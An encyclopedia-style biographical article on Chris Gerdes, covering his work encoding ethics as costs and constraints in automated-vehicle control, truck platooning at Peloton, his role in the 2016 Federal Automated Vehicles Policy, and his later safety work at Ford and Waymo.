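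Gerdes, Markus Maurer, Barbara Lenz and Hermann Winner edited a book on the technical, legal and social aspects of automated driving, published in German in 2015 and in English in 2016. His chapter with his doctoral student Sarah Thornton, *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), contains his best-known idea about machine ethics, which matches two traditions in moral philosophy to two parts of an optimization problem. An engineer can express consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, as a cost function, and deontology, which judges an act by whether it respects certain duties, as constraints.

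A simple cost for steering is

J = C₁·Σ e(i)² + C₂·Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The first sum adds the squares of the car's predicted distances e from its intended path at a series of moments. The second adds the changes in the steering angle δ from one moment to the next. The controller picks the steering commands that minimize J. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from the path, and raising C₁ does the opposite.

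Gerdes and Thornton advised engineers not to represent hitting a pedestrian as a cost-function term a million times larger than the others. Terms of very different sizes can cause problems in the calculation and produce abrupt commands. They also obscure the priority, which is that the car should avoid the pedestrian however sharply it has to steer. A constraint expresses this directly by ruling out every path that ends in a collision.

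Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, and the car still has to do something. Engineers handle this with a slack variable, a number s that measures how far the car breaks a constraint. If the car should stay at least a distance d from an obstacle, the controller requires

distance ≥ d − s, with s ≥ 0

and adds a large penalty W·s to the cost. With W large enough, s stays at zero whenever the car can keep its distance. When it cannot, the controller breaks the constraint by as little as possible, and different values of W determine which constraint gives way first.

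Gerdes and Thornton proposed an order of priorities modeled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A car's first priority should be to avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then other objects. They based the order on collisions instead of injuries because a car can classify what is in front of it, if imperfectly, but cannot reliably predict who will be hurt and how badly. Minimizing injuries could also penalize people for wearing helmets. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, had pointed out that a car designed to minimize injuries might choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet over one without, because the first is more likely to survive.

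Gerdes and Thornton also used Asimov's laws to examine the emergency button that returns control to a person in every automated car they knew of. A robot in Asimov's stories must disobey an order that would harm someone, so they asked whether a car that predicts a crash should still hand control to a driver who may have been reading. The car sees in all directions and probably sees better in the dark, but the driver may understand the situation better. They left the question open and noted that aircraft makers have decided it both ways.

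### A blocked lane and a double yellow line

People do not treat traffic laws as strict constraints. They roll through stop signs, drive slightly over the speed limit and cross double yellow lines, which prohibit passing on American roads, to get around double-parked cars. Gerdes and Thornton concluded that drivers weigh the law against safety and travel time, and suggested that automated cars might do so too.

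They simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, approaching an obstacle that blocks its lane. The car can stop, pass on the left in the oncoming lane, or pass on the right on the shoulder. If both edges of the lane are hard constraints, it can only stop. It then obeys the law but cannot continue, and both it and the obstacle block the road for everyone behind.

If crossing an edge instead carries a penalty, the controller can compare all three options. The penalty for crossing to the left can be low in a passing zone, but the constraint against collisions still applies, so the car passes only when no one is coming. Where a bend or hill hides oncoming traffic, Gerdes and Thornton would keep that penalty high however long the delay, and let the car use the shoulder if that is safe.

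Whether the car waits or passes depends on the size of the penalties. Suppose the controller plans ten seconds ahead and assigns a penalty of 1 point for each second at a standstill, 2 points for steering around the obstacle and W points for crossing the line. The total is 10 points for waiting and W + 2 for passing. The controller chooses the lower total, so the car passes if W is 5 and waits if W is 20. In the second case it keeps waiting, because the same calculation gives the same answer ten seconds later. To get it moving, the engineer would have to lower W as the wait grows longer, which means deciding how many minutes of delay justify breaking the law.

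Compromising between two aims can also be worse than choosing either one. In October 2015, Gerdes showed reporters a driverless test car approaching sawhorses and traffic cones that represented a road crew beside a double yellow line. Rather than stop or give the crew comfortable room, the car swerved at the last moment and nearly hit the cones, according to NDTV's *A Stanford Professor's Quest to Fix the Major Flaw in Driverless Cars* (2015).

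Thornton, Selina Pan, Stephen Erlien and Gerdes developed the approach in a 2017 journal article, *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control*. Thornton's 2018 thesis under Gerdes, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, reports experiments with a real automated car on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. The car used model predictive control for steering, and the researchers compared different ways of treating path following, obstacles and traffic law. To set the weights, they drew on a third tradition, virtue ethics, which starts from the character a person should have in a given role. An automated taxi might therefore put more weight on its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might leave pedestrians a wider margin.

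These experiments showed that the choices change how a real car moves, but could not show which behavior is right, and they dealt with a stationary obstacle on a road the researchers had set up. Thornton's thesis also covers a harder case, a pedestrian who may or may not step into a crosswalk. The controller continually estimates the probability that the person will cross and sets the car's acceleration accordingly. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes this type of model, a partially observable Markov decision process, as the one automated cars are most likely to use. It argues that the important ethical questions are about how such a model works, and that the trolley problem (the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five) is a distraction from them.

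### Who sets the weights

One objection is that a number such as W puts a moral judgment into software, where the people it affects cannot see it. Gerdes and Thornton partly agreed, having warned that the trade-offs in a cost function can obscure how important a goal is. They replied that writing the priorities down as costs and constraints lets programmers, regulators and road users discuss them openly, whereas a human driver's priorities are not written down.

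The reply works only if companies disclose the weights and explain them in terms outsiders can follow. A regulator would learn little from "W = 20" but could debate whether two minutes of delay justify crossing the line. Gerdes never presented the method as a source of moral answers. He told Newman in 2014 that his group could not say which ethical framework was right, and that this question needed discussion. At that time, the center's partners, including Audi, Volkswagen, Ford and Nissan, had shown more interest in other parts of its software.

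He returned to the choice of framework in a 2020 conference paper, *The Virtues of Automated Vehicle Safety*, which matched existing approaches to vehicle safety with the ethical theories behind them. Drawing on virtue ethics, it ranked care for other people above civility, meaning obedience to the letter of the law. In 2022 he found much the same ranking in the law.

### A duty of care

Gerdes and several colleagues at Ford asked whether the company's policy of always following the law could apply to automated cars. Their paper in the *Journal of Law and Mobility*, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), draws on court decisions and jury instructions as well as the traffic code. Under US law, every driver owes other road users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable steps to avoid hitting them. The law also recognizes a defense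 of necessity, which allows a driver to break a traffic rule to prevent a serious and imminent harm if no reasonable legal alternative exists and the violation does less harm than it prevents. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), for example, the state's highest criminal court wrote that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it.

D'Amato and colleagues derived an order of priorities from this. The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and it may not break that duty to one person to avoid hitting another. It must also follow the traffic code unless a collision is imminent, obeying the code would not prevent it, and the maneuver that breaks the code endangers no one else.

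To program this, they put three boundaries around the car. When everyone is outside the widest one, the car is free to drive comfortably. The next marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the innermost marks a collision. When someone suddenly gets too close, the controller gives up comfort first, then the duty-of-care distance to that person, and then, to prevent a collision, compliance with the traffic code. It never gives up the duty-of-care distance to a third party. Before crossing a line, it must also predict that by the end of the maneuver the car will be driving legally again or have reached a safe state.

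Suppose that, on a road with a double yellow line, a pedestrian steps out too close in front of the car for it to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. The order of priorities Gerdes and Thornton proposed in 2016 could give the opposite result in the second case, because it ranked avoiding pedestrians above avoiding other vehicles.

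This is the most debatable part of the proposal. People in two modern cars might survive a collision that would kill a pedestrian, but the rule still forbids swerving into the other car. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledged that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. Gerdes defended the principles to Stanford HAI by arguing that a crash should not be diverted onto people who follow the rules, and that no car can calculate the injuries from a crash that has not happened. The second argument is weaker when the difference in risk is large and obvious, so his defense rests mainly on the first.

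Gerdes's view of traffic law also changed. In 2016 he and Thornton suggested treating it as a cost to weigh against other goals, partly because the public might not accept cars that slowed everyone down. By 2022 he and his coauthors wanted automated cars to obey every explicit rule unless a collision was imminent. He told Stanford HAI that a car has no legal basis for speeding just because people around it do. If automated cars obey the code, lowering a speed limit will slow them down, and elected officials keep control over how they drive. D'Amato and colleagues accepted that this would mean some loss of mobility. They advised companies that consider a rule pointless to raise it with regulators.

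Engineers must still use judgment to convert words such as "reasonable" and "prudent" into distances in meters. A larger distance is not always safer, because it can rule out a gap the car could have used to escape. Court decisions are only partly helpful because few traffic cases reach an appeals court and each ruling binds only one state. In the blocked-road example, whether the car may cross the center line depends on the wording of the local code. If the code lets drivers cross to avoid an obstruction, the car may treat a double-parked vehicle as one and pass when the way is clear.

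Gerdes told The Stanford Daily in 2015 that many drivers cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist more room, and that this violated California's vehicle code even though they meant well. Under the 2022 principles, an automated car facing the same rule on a narrow road, with no imminent collision, would have to stay behind the cyclist until it could pass legally.

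## The Department of Transportation, Peloton, Ford and Waymo

Gerdes has also worked on automated vehicles outside the university, first at a startup and later for the federal government, Ford and Waymo.

### Peloton and truck platooning

In 2011 Gerdes co-founded Peloton Technology with Joshua Switkes, who had studied lane keeping in his lab. The company applied platooning, the subject of Gerdes's dissertation, to trucks, which use less fuel when they drive close together. He served as Peloton's principal scientist until he joined the Department of Transportation, according to a biography from Government Executive.

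The rear truck saves fuel because it drives through air that the lead truck has already set moving. The lead truck saves a little too, because the truck behind it weakens the suction at its tail. If a loaded truck at 29 m/s (65 mph) faces 3,000 N of air resistance and 2,100 N of rolling resistance, cutting the air resistance by 15 percent would reduce the total by about 9 percent. The saving generally grows as the gap shrinks, so the engineers must work out how close the trucks can safely drive.

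If the lead truck brakes and the rear truck brakes equally hard after a delay of t seconds, the gap shrinks by vt, where v is their initial speed. At 29 m/s, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react loses about 44 m of the gap. A radio link that triggers the rear truck's brakes within a tenth of a second cuts that loss to about 3 m. A rear truck that can slow at only 5.5 m/s², following one that slows at 6 m/s², needs about 6 m more to stop, so the truck with the stronger brakes should drive behind.

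The short gap therefore depends on the radio link. In a January 2017 talk at MIT, *Chris Gerdes (Stanford) on Technology, Policy and Vehicle Safety*, Gerdes said Peloton had found many places where the link dropped out. Cell phone towers seemed to be interfering, although they were not supposed to transmit on that frequency.

### Chief innovation officer

Gerdes's government job came about after a phone call from the White House and then a meeting in San Francisco with Anthony Foxx, the secretary of transportation. Foxx told Gerdes he would be surprised by how much influence he could have. Gerdes took leave from Stanford and started in February 2016.

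Gerdes told Peña (2019), in *The Role of a Chief Innovation Officer in the Federal Government*, that he wanted to encourage innovation among the department's staff, reduce the internal barriers to it, and find ways to support innovation elsewhere. He had no budget or staff of his own and relied on volunteers. He thought this helped, because he could work with people at any level of the department. He called himself a "Chief Facilitator of Innovation" rather than "the Chief Innovator."

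Much of the work was coaching. Gerdes ran workshops that he described in Federal News Network's *HHS, DoT making the buzz around innovation a reality* as coming "with a warranty", meaning that anyone who had trouble using the methods afterward could call him for help. He set aside a few minutes of the weekly leadership meeting to highlight employees who were trying something new. When staff told him a plan was illegal, he sometimes took it to the department's lawyers, because he had found that many supposed legal barriers were rumors. He said the lawyers were glad to join the discussion early.

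Gerdes also urged employees to build prototypes. He advised them to think of the simplest way to test an idea, make it simpler still, and commit to a first step within 30 to 60 days. In the Volpe Center's *Government at the Speed of Silicon Valley* (2016), he accepted that government has good reasons to move slowly, including the division of power between its branches. But he said the moon landing followed a long series of smaller missions that each taught engineers something.

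His example of a prototype in transportation was a trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which nearly 3,000 vehicles exchanged information by radio in 2012 and 2013. Its success led the department to provide up to $42 million for three more pilots, in New York City, Tampa and Wyoming. He also called the Smart City Challenge a prototype. Cities competed with plans for their transportation systems, and Columbus, Ohio, won $40 million from the department.

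It is hard to tell how much difference the post made. Peña found that the evidence on federal chief innovation officers was largely anecdotal and warned that progress may stall when an officer leaves. Gerdes called his year "something of a prototype" and hoped to leave a playbook for his successors.

He also represented the department on a White House subcommittee on artificial intelligence. He accompanied Foxx to a meeting of G7 transport ministers in Japan, where the US delegation proposed sharing test methods for automated vehicles. Most other countries approve a car before its maker can sell it, while American manufacturers certify their own cars, but both systems need tests.

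Gerdes urged engineers to take part in policymaking by commenting on proposals and meeting officials. He told a computing conference that policymakers do use good technical information when they have it, according to FedScoop's *DOT needs engineers' help with automated vehicle policy*. He wanted engineers' advice on, among other things, how to combine fixed rules with machine learning. Programmers cannot write a rule for every situation, but a car that learns only from people will copy their mistakes.

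### The Federal Automated Vehicles Policy

The largest project of his year in government was the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which the department released in September 2016. Federal safety standards set minimum requirements for vehicles, and each standard needs an objective test. None dealt with automated driving, so a company could automate an ordinary car that met the existing standards and put it on the road without federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road-safety agency, could order a recall if the car proved unreasonably dangerous.

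Gerdes estimated that a new standard takes at least two years to make and more often seven. The department chose voluntary guidance because it could issue it sooner. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) has four parts: guidance for companies on vehicle performance, a model policy for the states, an explanation of the agency's existing powers, and a list of new powers it might need. One of these powers was to approve automated vehicles before they are sold, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with aircraft. The department described this option without endorsing it.

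The guidance for companies applied mainly to "highly automated vehicles," in which the system rather than the driver monitors the road. NHTSA planned to ask each company for a safety assessment letter covering 15 areas.

| Area | What NHTSA asked companies to do |
|---|---|
| Data recording and sharing | Record malfunctions, crashes and near misses, and plan how to share the data |
| Privacy | Tell owners what data the car collects and give them choices about its use |
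| System safety | Design the car to reach a safe state when hardware or software fails |
| Cybersecurity | Assess threats and report weaknesses to the rest of the industry |
| Human-machine interface | Show whether the system is on, unavailable, faulty or handing over control |
| Crashworthiness | Protect occupants in every planned seating layout |
| Consumer education and training | Teach staff, dealers and buyers what the system can and cannot do |
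| Registration and certification | Describe the system to NHTSA and to the car's users |
| Post-crash behavior | Keep a car with damaged sensors out of automated mode until it is safe again |
| Federal, state and local laws | Plan how the car will obey traffic laws and keep up with changes |
| Ethical considerations | Make choices between conflicting goals deliberately and openly |
| Operational design domain | Define the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the system works |
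| Object and event detection and response | Show that the car can handle other road users, work zones and emergency vehicles |
| Fallback | Plan how the car will reduce risk after a failure, for example by stopping outside the traffic lane |
| Validation methods | Test the system with a mix of simulation, track and road driving |

For each area, a company official would mark whether the vehicle met the guidance, did not meet it or was not covered by it, and sign the entry. NHTSA wanted the letter at least four months before a company began testing a new automated feature on public roads, and another after any significant update. These requests could take effect only after a separate federal review of the paperwork they would create.

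The operational design domain let one set of guidance cover very different vehicles. A company could define its system as a highway feature or as a slow shuttle for sunny days in one part of Florida. The company then had to explain how the vehicle would stay within those limits and what it would do outside them. A car with a driver might hand control back to that person, but one that carries blind passengers needs another fallback.

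### Ethics and traffic law in the policy

In the passage on ethics, NHTSA named three goals of most drivers: safety, mobility and legality. The goals conflict when, for example, a double-parked car blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. NHTSA pointed out that a car's software may settle such conflicts even if nobody meant to write an ethical rule. It asked companies to make these decisions deliberately and to develop the algorithms openly with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. According to a note, the passage is meant to raise ethical questions, not answer them.

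NHTSA expected automated cars to obey traffic law wherever they operated, but also to handle situations in which human drivers break it for safety, such as crossing a double line to get around a broken-down vehicle. Companies were to have a process for independent testing of such cases, and might want to record data that could show the maneuver had improved safety. The federal guidance did not make these maneuvers legal, because it could not suspend state traffic law.

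In his MIT talk, Gerdes said the ethics item was not meant to make companies solve trolley problems. An engineer facing a runaway trolley, he said, would ask why it had no backup brake and why the side track had no fence. He was more interested in choices manufacturers already make. For instance, many automatic braking systems brake harder for a person than for a vehicle because hitting a person could do far more harm.

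He also questioned whether a double yellow line should mean the same thing for a computer as for a human driver. The line marks a place where people may not see oncoming traffic in time, but an automated car might be able to check whether the road is clear. If automated cars always followed the law, he said, "nobody will want to drive with them." By 2022 he had come to favor much stricter obedience to the traffic code.

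### What Gerdes contributed

The policy was a one-page outline when Gerdes arrived in February 2016, and he described months of editing and negotiation with the White House and other agencies. Federal News Network reported that he helped NHTSA with its deployment guidelines and with the roles of federal, state and local governments. Those subjects match the first two parts of the policy. The Computer History Museum credits him with helping to develop the policy, and Ford Authority's *Chris Gerdes Joins Ford Autonomous Vehicles LLC As Safety Advisor* places him on the team that drafted it.

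None of these accounts credits him with a particular passage, but it is reasonable to infer that he influenced the one on ethics. He and Sarah Thornton had used the same example of a blocked lane and a double yellow line in their work on constraints and costs, and had weighed safety, mobility and the law against one another. In the MIT talk he explained the reasons for the ethics item in detail and mentioned his earlier work with philosophers. But the department consulted many people, and the double yellow line is a familiar problem for anyone who drives, so the resemblance does not prove that he wrote the passage.

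### Criticism and the department's answers

An obvious weakness was that companies could ignore the guidance. NHTSA said it might make parts of it mandatory later, and its planned next steps included a rule requiring the safety letters. At MIT, someone asked Gerdes what would happen if a company's safety criteria were too weak for the public. He replied that the letters would at least reveal this, so people could discuss it. That would depend on how much the companies wrote, since NHTSA had asked for a concise summary.

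Gerdes also doubted that a fixed set of government tests would be enough. He said he could think of 20 tests for automated cars, but companies would design cars to pass them, and he would not feel much more confident about how the cars would handle real traffic.

At a U.S. Senate hearing on the guidance, one speaker praised the 15-point assessment but warned that many state and local governments were trying to regulate the technology themselves. The department addressed this in its model state policy, where it asked states to leave vehicle performance to federal regulators and keep their traditional responsibility for licensing, traffic law, insurance and liability. It could not force them to agree, because the guidance was voluntary. A federal safety standard would have overridden a different state standard on the same aspect of performance, but none existed for automated driving.

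Another response, Streetsblog California's *Will US DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safe for Walking* (2016), addressed the ethics passage and reported the argument that lower speeds would reduce the need for ethical calculations, because the risks would be smaller. Braking distances support this argument. On dry asphalt, a car needs about 11 m to stop from 50 km/h once its brakes take hold, but only about 4 m from 30 km/h, so the slower car can more often stop without having to choose whom to endanger. Lower speeds would not settle the case of the double-parked car, however, where the conflict is between delay and the law.

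Companies that have spent heavily on collecting data have little reason to give it away, so Gerdes proposed starting with information that is valuable to the public and costs a company little to share, such as the places where Peloton's radio link failed. His model was a system in which airlines share safety data anonymously through an outside research organization. It began with four airlines and had grown to about 40. Regulators do not use the data for enforcement, and an airline can compare itself with the others without knowing which is which. He thought data on rare and dangerous situations would be especially useful to share, because a neural network can learn to handle them only if its training data includes them.

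### What replaced the policy

The 2016 policy was meant to be updated about once a year. In *Cabinet Exit Memo*, Foxx (2017) counted 23 next steps that he was leaving to the federal government. In September 2017, the new administration replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0: A Vision for Safety*, which cut the assessment from 15 areas to 12, dropping ethical considerations, privacy, and registration and certification. According to Insurance Journal's *Automated Driving Systems*, the new version also clarified that companies did not need to wait before testing or deploying their systems. The revision left out systems that a driver must supervise, to which the 2016 policy had applied in part.

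Since 2021, federal regulators at NHTSA have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. The agency had previously learned of such crashes from the news, the police or companies that reported them voluntarily, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). In June 2025, it stopped requiring reports of some types of crashes that had seldom led to further inquiry. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

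NHTSA began to replace the 2017 guidance in July 2026. It plans to publish drafts on individual topics, take public comments and combine the chapters into one document, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. The topics it highlighted in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* include remote assistance, interactions with emergency responders and a vehicle's behavior after a crash, but not ethics.

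In the same announcement, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, although they do not meet all existing standards. The agency can now change the operating conditions of such an exemption as the technology develops. It also announced a three-year, $5 million partnership to help develop the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, nearly a decade after Gerdes argued in 2017 that standards would take too long to guide the technology's early years.

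### Advising Ford

Gerdes returned to Stanford in January 2017. In November 2020, Ford made him safety advisor to its self-driving subsidiary, Ford Autonomous Vehicles LLC, while he continued to co-direct the university's automotive center. Ford Authority reported that he would work with the company's engineers and its government affairs, safety and legal groups. Scott Griffith, the subsidiary's chief executive, called him "uniquely positioned" to guide the company and cited his laboratory's research on how cars move and how people drive, according to AutoVision News' *Ford Recruits New Self-Driving Vehicle Safety Advisor From Stanford University*.

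The role suited his work with Ford colleagues on traffic law and the duty of care, which they published in 2022. That October, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which had been developing their self-driving system.

### Field safety at Waymo

Gerdes is now professor emeritus at Stanford and Field Safety Architect at Waymo. According to FAV Summit, he develops practical methods for finding and reducing safety problems in automated vehicles on the road, and these methods must keep working as operations grow.

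Field safety deals with risks that appear once cars are in service. Staff collect reports of crashes, near misses and unexpected behavior, then judge how serious each problem is and how likely it is to recur. They may change the software, change how the company runs its fleet, or keep cars out of certain places or conditions.

Testing before launch cannot replace this work, because some dangerous situations are too rare to appear reliably in it. If one occurs on average once in 10 million miles, a million miles of testing has about a 10 percent chance of including it. A fleet that drives two million miles a week would encounter it about once every five weeks. A larger fleet reveals rare problems sooner, but it also exposes more people to each problem until the company fixes it.
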